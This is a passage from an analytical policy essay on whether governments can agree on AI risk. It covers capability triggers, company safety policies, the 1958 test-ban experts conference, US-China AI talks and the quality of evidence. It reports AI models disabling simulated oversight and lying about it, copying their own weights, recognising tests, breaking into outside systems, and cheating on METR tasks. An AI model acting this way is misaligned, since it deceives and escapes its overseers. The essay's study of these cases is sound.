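A larger *q* makes this amount bigger but cannot turn a loss into a gain. Two governments that put *q* at 90% and 5% should therefore both sign if they agree that the action would be worth taking once the capability existed. This is useful because people disagree so much about timing. However, the commitment does not help governments that disagree about *h*, *e* or *C*. Testing also costs money whether or not the capability ever appears, so a government that puts *q* near zero may decline to pay for it.

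A *red line* is simpler because it forbids something outright instead of permitting it under safeguards. In September 2025 more than 200 public figures, including Bengio, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026 and to enforce them. Maria Ressa announced it at the United Nations, several months before she joined the UN Panel. The call left governments to decide where the lines should be. In Geneva, Costa Rica suggested comparable risk categories, which would help countries define thresholds, but it did not attach an action to any category.

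*There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem* goes further and proposes a treaty between states that would take effect once someone found a red-line capability in a leading model. It argues that the most powerful countries, once they had signed, would have an interest in checking each other's compliance. They probably would, but they might not be able to. Rain gauges can be used to measure sulphur deposits, but a government would need access to a rival's unreleased model to find out what that model could do.

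### What OpenAI and Anthropic did

So far the best evidence on AI triggers comes from companies. OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into levels, the highest of which is Critical. On 7 August 2026, according to Reuters, it said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity, and it paused whatever internal work on the model did not meet stricter controls. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the rating. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

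OpenAI's example counts in favour of triggers. The company wrote down the level before it had a model that might reach it, then applied it to its own flagship product and restricted that product as a result, even though it was not yet sure the product had reached the level.

But OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after confirming the rating. Under the rules that the Carnegie Endowment described in 2024, OpenAI could not further develop a model that was still at the critical level after safeguards. A model could therefore be critical without safeguards and acceptable with them. OpenAI itself chose the level, ran the tests, set the consequences and judged whether the safeguards were good enough. It has also rewritten the rules since 2024. The trigger limited who could use the most dangerous features and delayed some work, but it did not stop the release.

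Anthropic's experience counts against triggers more directly. Its earlier policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, but the version it adopted in February 2026 dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic could have foreseen the disadvantage of stopping alone when it made the pledge, yet it removed the pledge as competition intensified.

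In August 2026, Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks after its models had broken into outside organisations during tests. A company can evidently slow down, at least briefly, without having promised to. But Anthropic acted after the harm, and a trigger is meant to prompt action before it.

### Whether a trigger between states could hold

A developer that knows the test can train its model to score below the threshold, or stop development just short of it. People who supply the data may also falsify it if the truth would hurt them, as Soviet whalers did. The usual remedy is outside measurement, which is why the Whaling Commission wanted observers. Karnofsky adds that testers should try hard to bring out a model's full abilities, and that the rule should apply when a model comes near the tripwire, to leave a margin for error. That margin helps only if the tests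 measure the model's real abilities, which is less certain when models recognise that they are being tested.

Honest testers can get the measurement wrong too. The RAINS team limited this problem by using improvements over a starting point, so that an error in both figures would partly cancel out. In later agreements they also let a country miss its target in one place if it did better elsewhere, which kept a single bad estimate from forcing huge costs on all of Europe. AI has no obvious equivalent, because a safe model does not make up for a dangerous one. For AI, it may be better to decide in advance who bears the burden of proof. A rule could treat a dangerous capability as present until tests rule it out, much as OpenAI did with Astra in August. That would cause more false alarms, making the rule more expensive and states with large AI industries less willing to sign it.

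The most damaging objection is that parties drop a trigger when it starts to work against their interests. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* makes a version of this point by imagining the conditions for a pause that people might have written in 2020, such as a model that appears to deceive or pretends to share its developers' aims. Models have now met or nearly met these conditions, and development continues. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because nobody signed those conditions and they are easy to choose with hindsight. If anything, it is a reason to write conditions down while people still agree on them. Anthropic's pledge is better evidence, because the company wrote it down and later removed it.

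Anthropic's pledge, however, bound only Anthropic. The company cited competition as its reason for not pausing, and that reason would be much weaker if every leading developer had to pause under the same conditions. A treaty could make each state's duty depend on the others' compliance. It would still need some penalty for states that left. Norway objected to the whaling moratorium and resumed commercial hunting in 1993, which shows how easily a state can opt out. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions worked partly because no large country wanted to lose the trade. A trade threat would have less influence on the United States or China, and each would hesitate to pause based only on the other's promise.

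States could begin with an action that requires so little of them that none would gain much by dropping it. For example, a government might have to notify the others within a few days when a developer in its country rates a model at the highest level of danger. Under this rule, the United States would have had to report Astra at the start of September 2026. A notice would not make anyone safer by itself, and a company might avoid giving the rating to avoid the notice. But governments would find out whether they could trust each other's reports before a pause depended on them.

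## The case for a reading agreed first by the leading AI states

A duty to report dangerous models would fall on very few governments. According to figures Ressa gave in July, American and Chinese institutions produced 94 of the 107 notable AI models of 2025. Some people therefore argue that these two states should first agree on what the evidence requires, and that others can join later. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece for Caixin, Gilad Abiri calls the talks that the two governments began in September a good first step and proposes that they next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system.

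The first of three arguments is that two states can prevent most of the harm. If nearly all the leading developers are American or Chinese, a restriction that both countries adopt would achieve most of what a worldwide one would, and including 190 more governments would mainly increase the number that could block it.

The second is that two states can bargain. In the earlier example, a restriction cost one state 10 and the other 50, and it would spare each of them half of a harm of 1,000. At a probability of 8%, each expects to avert a loss of 40. The low-cost state would come out 30 ahead and the high-cost state 10 behind, so the high-cost state refuses. But if the low-cost state offers it something worth 20, such as lower tariffs, both end up 10 ahead. A deal of this kind is possible whenever the harm they avert together exceeds what they pay together:

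2 × 500 × p > 10 + 50

This holds when *p* is above 6%, whereas without compensation the high-cost state would act only if *p* were above 10%. The drawback is that the state would be acting to get lower tariffs while still not believing that the finding justified the restriction, so it might drop the restriction if the tariffs went back up.

The third part concerns secrets. Developers and intelligence agencies hold the most useful evidence about dangerous capabilities, and some of it would help an attacker. No government would show that evidence to the 192 other UN members. Showing it to only one other government is easier in principle, but here that government is the rival from which each side most wants to keep secrets. Both difficulties came up when scientists from rival states last tried to settle a technical question for their governments.

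### The 1958 Conference of Experts

In 1958 only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had nuclear weapons. The three were considering a test ban, and each side feared the other would cheat. President Eisenhower and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed by letter to have scientists find out whether cheating could be detected. Experts from the United States, Britain, France and Canada met experts from the Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Romania in Geneva on 1 July. James Fisk of Bell Laboratories led the Americans, and the geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov led the Soviet team. The Americans insisted that the talks were purely technical and committed nobody to a ban. The Soviet government, which wanted a ban, sent a senior diplomat along with its scientists.

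Tests in the open air were easy to detect because they scatter radioactive debris and send out pressure waves that instruments can pick up far away. Underground tests were harder to identify because an explosion in rock shakes the ground much as an earthquake does. To tell the two apart, seismologists mainly relied on the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so every station should record a first push away from the source. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, so some stations record a push and others a pull. The first movement has to stand out from the background, so smaller explosions require more stations, and closer ones.

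The number of stations therefore depended on how small a test the governments wanted to detect. The Americans first argued for about 650 control posts, enough to identify underground explosions down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT, about a fifteenth of the Hiroshima bomb). The Soviet experts proposed 100 to 110. The British worked out a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten ships, which had a higher threshold for underground tests than the American proposal.

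On 21 August the conference ended with a unanimous report. The experts placed 37 of the posts in Asia, 24 in North America, six in Europe and 60 on islands, and wanted about 30 staff at each. They concluded that the network would have a good chance of detecting and identifying explosions of one kiloton or more between the ground and an altitude of 10 kilometres. They also expected it to recognise about 90% of the continental earthquakes that were as strong as a five-kiloton underground explosion, leaving between 20 and 100 unexplained events a year that inspectors could visit.

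The next day, Eisenhower offered to negotiate a treaty and to suspend American tests for a year once talks began, provided the Soviet Union did not test either. Negotiations opened in Geneva on 31 October. Few expert reports have led rival governments to act so quickly, although the experts had not recommended a ban.

### How new data reopened the conclusions

The estimates for underground tests rested almost entirely on a single explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier in September 1957. In October 1958, just before the talks opened, the United States set off several more underground explosions in Nevada. Their seismic signals were weaker than the experts had expected from the Rainier data, which meant that smaller and far more common earthquakes could be mistaken for an explosion of a given size. The first movement in the signals was also harder to read than the experts had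 assumed.

American negotiators presented the new data in Geneva on 5 January 1959. By their analysis, the network would perform roughly as well at 20 kilotons as the experts had promised it would at five. Then Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that setting off a test in a very large underground cavity might weaken the signal by a factor of 300 or more. Nobody had tried this with a nuclear explosion, but if he was right, no network of reasonable size could rule out cheating.

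The Soviet government regarded the 1958 report as settled and at first refused to discuss the new data. It had some reason for suspicion. The data came only from the American side, and some of the scientists who emphasized them most, including Latter, opposed a test ban. More unexplained earthquakes would also mean more foreign inspectors on Soviet territory, which Moscow considered a cover for spying. Moscow did agree to a technical meeting on high-altitude tests, which reached joint conclusions in the summer of 1959 about how to detect them.

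On 25 November, a second group, again under Fisk and Fedorov, began discussing underground tests. Its members agreed on some improvements to the instruments but disagreed on whether the Nevada data showed what the Americans claimed and on what evidence should entitle inspectors to visit a site. They ended their talks in December with separate statements. Later that month, Eisenhower publicly accused the Soviet experts of following political guidance.

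Fisk and Fedorov had led their countries' experts to agreement sixteen months earlier, so hostility between the scientists is a poor explanation for the disagreement in late 1959. In 1958 each side could compromise without giving up much, because there was no treaty yet. By late 1959 every change in the estimated number of earthquakes implied a change in the number of inspections, which negotiators were already fighting over. The governments also had no agreed way to revise the experts' conclusions, so the American data looked like an attempt to back out of the agreement. The ozone treaty, by contrast, required a review every four years.

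In 1962 American researchers revised their estimates again, concluding that the Soviet Union had substantially fewer earthquakes that could be mistaken for nuclear tests than they had thought. Washington then lowered its demand for inspections. In early 1963 it wanted seven a year and Moscow offered three, and they never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed with Britain that August banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could monitor from outside the other's territory, but not underground. Scientists had established where a ban would be easy to verify, but the number of inspections each side wanted for underground tests depended on how much it feared cheating and how much it feared spies.

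### What Chinese and Western experts have agreed on AI

AI experts have already reached agreement across the same kind of divide. Chinese and Western scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety have gone well beyond findings and agreed on policy readings. In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, and that none should help people build weapons of mass destruction. In Venice that September they asked states to set up authorities that could detect and respond to AI incidents, and to agree on how to prepare for emergencies. In Shanghai in July 2025 they called on developers to show that their systems are safe before deploying them. However, the participants signed for themselves, and the statements bind no government.

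Singapore's government has assembled a larger group. Casper and Mindermann (2026) coordinated the writing of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Bengio, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, who all take part in the International Dialogues, sat on its steering committee, so the two efforts are not independent evidence of agreement. The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, researchers from a Chinese state institute, and officials from Britain, Japan, South Korea, India and the EU, but nobody from an American government agency.

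The group's highest priorities include tests that still work when a model recognises that it is being tested, and ways of checking developers who now use AI to oversee other AI. Casper and Mindermann argue that rivals can agree on such research because it "serves every party at little to no competitive cost", at least outside sensitive intellectual property. That is probably true, and it is also why the agreement demands so little. In the earlier two-state example, both states would fund a research programme even at a probability of 1%.

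They call the text "not a policy document", and the contributors took part as individuals, so it commits no government either. Yet it contains one claim that would place a burden on developers. According to the text, existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. A government that accepted this would find it hard to answer the UN Panel's finding on control with research funding alone.

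Governments themselves take part in the third effort, an international network of public AI institutes that began work in November 2024. Its ten founding members included the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU. The institutes have run several joint tests. In 2025, they tested AI agents in several languages on tasks involving fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks. The main purpose was to compare methods, because small differences in how a test is run or scored can give two institutes different results for the same model. Agreed methods would help two governments trust each other's measurements, much as common seismographs would have in 1959. But the members have no duty to act on a result, and China, one of the two states that matter most, was not a founding member.

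None of the three has the joint government mandate that gave the 1958 conference its influence. Eisenhower and Khrushchev had asked the question and sent the experts, so they had to respond to the answer. The US and Chinese governments have put no such joint question to the scientists who signed in Venice or Singapore.

### The US-China dialogue

In September, however, the United States opened a dialogue on AI risk with China alone, seven months after voting against the UN Panel's members. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first round. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), it took place within the two countries' trade consultations, so the setting at least allows the kind of bargain described above.

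After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, each government published its own account, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The accounts differ mostly in what they call the technology, because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". The accounts differed more after the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) presents what Bessent told CNBC alongside the report from Xinhua, China's state news agency.

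| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| Shenzhen meeting | Humans always take part in military decisions, and no major military action is left to AI | The two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control |

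No written statement from the talks contained the military understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned no limits on military systems, and that Xi and President Biden had agreed in 2024 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers more, but nobody has said what counts as a major action, or whether a commander must approve each strike or only the operation.

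Both governments now say that humans should stay in charge of AI. This is only an aim, and a government that shares it could still choose to pause, fund research or wait. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow development. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Washington also tightened its limits on Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in the week of the Shenzhen meeting.

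The incident channel is more concrete. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who imagines AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. Neither government has a clear way to assure the other that such an intrusion is not a deliberate attack. The break-in at Hugging Face makes this scenario easy to picture. Both sides would benefit from a quick explanation, whatever they think about the long-term danger. But the published sentences do not define an incident. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, listed the questions the November round would have to settle: how to grade risks, which events to report, how fast, with what information, and what happens if a government fails to report. Answering them would make the channel close to a pre-agreed trigger.

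It is unclear whether that round produced any of them. On 24 November, five days after the presidents met, Caixin still described the next exchange as due that month, so the summit apparently did not count. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan, reported that both sides had confirmed the exchange for the 27th. That would have met the deadline, but no result appears to be public. As far as is publicly known, the two governments have agreed to talk, to warn each other about undefined incidents and, on the American account, to keep humans in military decisions. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP, in the report carried by The Straits Times, that an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. He also thought that Trump's confidence in the American lead made it easier for Trump to approve the talks, which suggests that they could suffer if the lead shrank.

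### The states left out

Other governments have reasons to reject a reading that Washington and Beijing negotiate. At the Global Dialogue in Geneva, Chad's minister had already objected to control of AI by so few, and the G77 wants developing countries to have a full say in the rules. Their complaint is about more than status, because in the decision rule each state counts the harm it expects to suffer itself. If a restriction mainly burdens two states while much of the harm it addresses would fall on the other 190 or so, the two will settle on a weaker restriction than the world as a whole would want, even if both are sincere about the evidence.

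Supporters reply that a small agreement can grow, and the test ban is their best example. Three governments wrote the 1963 treaty, and about a hundred other states signed it within months. But France and China, the states that most wanted to test, did not sign. France, whose scientists had helped write the 1958 report, first tested a bomb in 1960 and continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974. China first tested in 1964 and continued atmospheric tests until 1980. So the supporters' argument holds for most states, which gave up nothing by joining, but is much weaker for the few with a programme of their own.

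With AI, the two founding states, the United States and China, may not even agree on whether or how to include more countries. Yuyuan Tantian said that the talks should let more countries be heard, and China voted for the UN Panel. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. A US-China understanding could still spread without a UN body if other governments copied its definitions and reporting rules, which would place little burden on them.

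The leading AI states may not have long to agree. Casper and Mindermann give estimates that models anyone can download are three to twelve months behind the leading ones. A capability that only American and Chinese developers have this winter could therefore be on computers in any country by the end of next year, whereas France and China needed years and large state programmes to build a nuclear bomb. A bilateral agreement on how to test and contain the leading models would limit the spread of a new capability for roughly three to twelve months, unless it also covered which models the two countries' companies may publish.

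## Is the evidence on AI risk firm enough to settle a policy choice?

An agreement on AI, whether between two governments or 193, has to start from findings that none of them can easily dispute. Researchers have some such findings, but most of these concern harms that governments can act against cheaply. The case for expensive measures, such as a pause, rests largely on laboratory tests, trends and forecasts.

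AI changes faster than researchers can collect evidence about its effects, so governments risk acting either too early or too late. Bengio and colleagues describe this as the *evidence dilemma*. The UN Panel calls it "serious but not insurmountable".

### Why the dilemma supports both action and delay

Supporters of early action can point to irreversible steps, such as letting anyone download a model, since the developer cannot recall the copies. Those who favor delay can cite rules that have become outdated. For example, some governments decide which models to regulate by the amount of computing power used in training. Bengio and colleagues note that developers can now also improve a model by letting it use more computing power when it answers, which such a rule does not count.

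Which argument is stronger depends on what the action costs and how quickly the chance to act disappears. In the earlier example, two states faced a harm of 1,000, and a restriction that prevented half of it cost one state 10 and the other 50. Suppose experts know only that the probability of harm is equally likely to be 2% or 14%, and that they will learn which in a year. A state that acts now expects to avert 8% of 500, or 40. A state that waits can avoid the cost if the probability turns out to be 2%, but a restriction adopted a year later will prevent less of the harm.

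| | Expected gain from acting now | From waiting, if the restriction then prevents 45% | From waiting, if it then prevents 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-cost state | 30 | 26.5 | 16 |
| High-cost state | −10 | 6.5 | 0 |

The low-cost state should act now in either case. The high-cost state should wait if a later restriction would still prevent 45% of the harm, because at a probability of 14% the restriction would avert an expected harm of 63 at a cost of 50. If a later restriction would prevent only 30%, the state will never act, since it would avert only 42 even at 14%, the highest probability the evidence could show. The evidence would then have come too late, as the UN Panel fears. But acting early would also have been a bad bet for the high-cost state, given what it knew at the start.

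Neither assessment gives numbers like these for any real policy. A government can therefore cite the dilemma to support whichever course already suited its interests.

### How firm the findings of 2026 are

The firmest findings concern harm that has already happened. According to the UN Panel, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025. Criminals also use AI for fraud and cyberattacks. But Bengio and colleagues found little systematic data on how common or severe the harms from AI-generated content are. The lack of data hardly matters for images of child abuse, which governments widely agree should be illegal, but it matters more for a rule that would burden legitimate businesses.

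A well-documented effect in one country may also not occur in another. The UN Panel reports that employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect. It concludes that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. American and Danish policymakers could both accept that conclusion and adopt opposite policies on jobs.

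Laboratory results are less firm evidence of what models will do in ordinary use. In one set of tests, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In at least one study, a model copied what researchers had told it were its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a new server. Such tests show that models can act this way when researchers design conditions to provoke it, but not how often they would do so elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues add that the models typically failed in basic ways or were caught. The attack on Hugging Face is stronger evidence in one respect, because the agents broke into a real company's systems, although they too were taking a test.

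Trends are firm as descriptions of the past, but extrapolating from them is less reliable. The UN Panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months. Bengio and colleagues point out that these tasks lack many of the complications of real work, such as incomplete information, so progress on them may overstate how quickly systems are improving at real work.

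The evidence is weakest for the proposed policies that require the greatest sacrifices. States need relatively little evidence to justify a ban on AI-generated abuse images, and there are already documented cases. Any state with a large AI industry would need much stronger evidence before agreeing to a pause on autonomous systems, but supporters of a pause have to argue from laboratory results, trends and forecasts.

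The UN Panel lists seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions:

- whether productivity gains on single tasks will add up across an economy
- what AI will do to jobs
- how much AI helps non-state groups misuse chemical and biological technologies
- AI's environmental impact
- the effects of its global supply chain
- whether governance measures work
- the long-term effects on individuals and societies

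The doubt about governance measures affects every policy because it concerns *e*, the share of harm that an action would prevent. A government could be certain of a danger and still not know whether a given policy would reduce it.

Loss of control is not on the list, but the Panel offers the list only as examples, so the omission may mean little. It may also reflect the Panel's claim, which was that nobody has reliable control methods. Experts can be confident of that without knowing how likely a catastrophe is, and they disagree sharply about the likelihood. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

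### What experts forecast

For the 2026 Safety Report, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, prepared four scenarios for AI in 2030. If progress stalls, AI systems can do many tasks that take people hours, but they remain unreliable and need a lot of help. If progress slows, they are useful assistants. If it continues at its recent rate, they complete many professional tasks that take a person a month. If it accelerates, they match or surpass people at intellectual work. The OECD judged all four plausible, and Bengio and colleagues found little consensus among experts about which is most likely.

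This leaves governments to choose their own weights. To simplify, suppose there are only two scenarios, slow progress with a 1% probability of harm and fast progress with a 15% probability. If *w* is the weight a government gives to fast progress, its overall probability is

p = 1% + 14% × w

The low-cost state, with a threshold of 2%, acts if *w*, the weight it gives to fast progress, is above about 7%. The high-cost state, with a threshold of 10%, acts only if *w* is above about 64%. If both governments settled on a weight of 30%, they would put the probability of harm at 5.2%, and only the low-cost state would act. It could act even if it thought fast progress less likely than the high-cost state did. No scientist can currently tell them which weights are right. The IPCC's fixed terms for likelihood would not help, because using them requires a probability.

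Surveys of experts do not supply the weights either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If it does arrive by then, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. The definition required the AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

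The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, makes a narrower prediction in its August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). It estimates when there will be an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The update moved the group's expected date slightly earlier. Such a system could arrive many years before one that outperforms the best lawyers and accountants, so the two groups do not necessarily contradict each other. Ministers could quote the coding forecast to support regulating soon, or the year 2050 to support waiting.

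Getting experts to agree would also leave much of the range of forecasts in place. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. If they measured variation by variance, as is usual, removing all the disagreement would leave the range about 70% as wide (the square root of one half is 0.71), and only new evidence could narrow it further.

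Economists would still disagree about much of AI's economic impact even if they knew how AI would develop. A footnote in the UN Panel's report describes a large survey of economists and other forecasters in which the vast majority of the disagreement remained when respondents assumed the same rate of AI progress. According to the Panel, they disagreed mainly about how labour markets would absorb AI. This casts doubt on Bengio's view that most of economists' disagreement about jobs comes from different expectations of AI's capabilities.

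Small samples are another problem. Bengio and colleagues cite a pilot survey on whether AI research might soon speed up enough to make six years of progress in two. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. METR (2025) ran the survey with the Forecasting Research Institute and asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters. In groups this small, a few different answers could have changed either median, and neither median is precise enough for a government to decide whether the chance is above a threshold of 10%.

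### Findings that age, and evidence that companies hold

Other sciences also produce wide ranges of estimates, but their findings usually stay current long enough for governments to discuss them. The length of tasks AI can do would grow about threefold between one annual UN report and the next if it doubles every seven months, and eightfold if it doubles every four.

The 2026 Safety Report, released in February, contained a figure that was clearly out of date by June. The report covers evidence published before December 2025, and in it Bengio and colleagues wrote that the best systems succeeded half the time on software tasks of just over two hours. METR's lowest estimate for one new model was above 11 hours by June, though the comparison is rough because METR had revised its set of tasks in the meantime.

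Forecasts can go out of date just as fast. Experts in a survey cited in the Safety Report gave AI a 50% chance of solving 75% of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, by 2030. The UN Panel reported a best score of 88% in 2026. The two figures may refer to slightly different sets of problems. Still, a government that had planned around the forecast would have prepared years too late.

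Older findings can still be right. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control, which they define as regaining control being impossible or extremely costly. The attack on Hugging Face five months later did not meet that definition. But a government wanting to rely on the February judgement would now need someone to check it, and the people best placed to do so work for the developers.

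Those developers hold much of the evidence. They know what data they trained a model on and what went wrong during development, and they have internal systems more capable than the ones they sell. Outsiders cannot repeat the work because developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. There are good reasons for some of the secrecy, such as protecting a model from theft. Even so, the companies that would be regulated largely decide what policymakers can know.

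Independent testers depend on these companies too. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided a version without the usual safeguards and access to the model's raw reasoning. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve what METR published. METR still reported that the model cheated more than any public model it had tested in the same way, so OpenAI evidently did not block bad news, but readers can't tell whether it removed anything. To rely on the report, a Chinese official would have to trust both an American company and an American tester, which is a lot to ask given the rivalry between the two countries.

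### Three results for one model

METR usually measures a model's capability by its *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR normally counts an attempt as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole. Sol did this so often that its result depended on how METR scored the cheating, and R&D World gives the values for all three scoring methods.

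| Treatment of cheating | Sol's 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

The highest of the three values is about 24 times the lowest. At a doubling time of four to seven months, that gap corresponds to progress over a period of one and a half to more than two and a half years. The upper end of the confidence interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not regard any of the values as a robust measurement of what Sol can do.

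Each way of scoring has some merit. A company that wants the model to do tasks properly should count cheating as failure. A government worried about what an agent might achieve by any means has some reason to count it as success, although finding a loophole in a test does not prove that a model could do the long task properly. If two states had agreed to restrict models with a horizon above 100 hours, they could use the same test and still disagree about whether Sol had crossed that threshold.

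According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, METR's results become unstable for tasks of 16 hours or more even when a model doesn't cheat, because only five of its 228 tasks are meant to take that long. METR did not think Sol was far ahead of other leading models, but it reached this view without a reliable number.

The attempt to measure a leading model's time horizon failed, but it produced one fairly firm finding, that the model often broke the rules of its tests. This may be more useful to a government worried about controlling AI than the time horizon would have been.

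### How much evidence to demand before acting

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that governments will systematically neglect some risks if they demand a high standard of evidence before regulating. Companies choose what to disclose, and researchers find it easier to study familiar harms than unprecedented ones, so a lack of evidence may not mean that a risk is small. The paper also notes that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s called for more evidence as a way to delay regulation.

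The tobacco comparison fits AI only partly. By 1964 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, whereas nobody has comparable evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe. The comparison works better as a warning about who holds the evidence, since tobacco companies also kept things they knew about their products from the public.

Rishi Bommasani and colleagues put more weight on the quality of evidence in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in Science the same year. They want credible evidence to guide policy, and policy to speed up the production of that evidence. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), Bommasani defines rigorous evidence as information from methods that are transparent, replicable and sound. He acknowledges that evidence and consensus often emerge slowly, but thinks pursuing them aggressively is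 better than making policy without them. Writing before the UN Panel existed, he argues that the Safety Report only gathers evidence, and so proposes that NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, develop a consensus among researchers.

A strict version of his definition would exclude much of what anyone knows about the most advanced models. For example, outsiders could not replicate METR's test of Sol without the access that OpenAI gave METR. This supports the argument of Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell. But a government that accepted weak evidence of every danger would have no way to choose between dangers, and might use up its political support acting on the wrong one. The two groups disagree mainly about what to do until better evidence arrives, particularly whether a regulator must show danger before restricting a developer.

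The two groups still agree on measures that would produce more evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell say this should be the first aim of regulation, and their 15 proposed goals include outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Bommasani and colleagues recommend testing before release, monitoring for harm afterwards, more disclosure of safety practices and legal protection for independent researchers. Despite their dispute over standards, Casper and Bommasani worked on the same set of findings as members of the writing group for the 2026 Safety Report.

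### Disclosure and testing as agreed readings

Measures that produce evidence make sense whether AI progress is fast or slow, and they are a small burden compared with a pause. They may appeal most to the states that are reluctant to restrict AI. In the example where the probability of harm was either 2% or 14%, the low-cost state would act in both cases, so learning the answer would not improve its decision. Without the answer, the high-cost state would do nothing. If it could learn the answer at once, it would act only at 14%, for a gain of 70 − 50 = 20. The 14% case occurs half the time, so the information is worth 10 to that state.

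Bengio and colleagues report that China, the European Union and the United States have all called for measures that produce more evidence and have begun to introduce them, including safety evaluations, disclosure, whistleblower protection and incident reports. Disclosure and independent testing are therefore the policy readings of the present evidence most likely to be agreed. But so far these are mostly separate measures for each government's own use. A state with leading developers might want to know what their models can do without wanting its rival to know. A government that has already decided against restrictions would also gain nothing from a test result that embarrassed it.

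Another danger is that both sides agree on testing because it postpones the harder decision of what to do if a model fails. Unless governments have agreed what action follows from a test result, a state that wants to delay can always ask for another test.

Better access alone will not make the tests conclusive, because METR had unusually good access to Sol and still could not measure it. The UN Panel notes that realistic tests cost more to build than simple quizzes and that few organisations have invested enough in them. If states want independent testing to be conclusive, they will have to fund harder and longer tests as well as require developers to take part. A break-in at another company is evidence whether or not the model would have passed a test, but incident reports arrive only after something has gone wrong.

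## Does government approval of the text help or harm agreement?

Better testing would give governments firmer findings, but a government can still disown a finding it didn't write. The IPCC makes this harder by having government delegates approve the summary of each report line by line, a step that neither AI assessment has.

Rasmus Helveg-Petersen, then Denmark's climate minister, said that this procedure "eliminates the option of people inventing their own numbers", and that governments have to agree on the facts before they can decide what to do (quoted in Skeptical Science). The objection is that a government that can approve a sentence can also block it, and it has most reason to block findings that would require it to act.

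### From outline to accepted report

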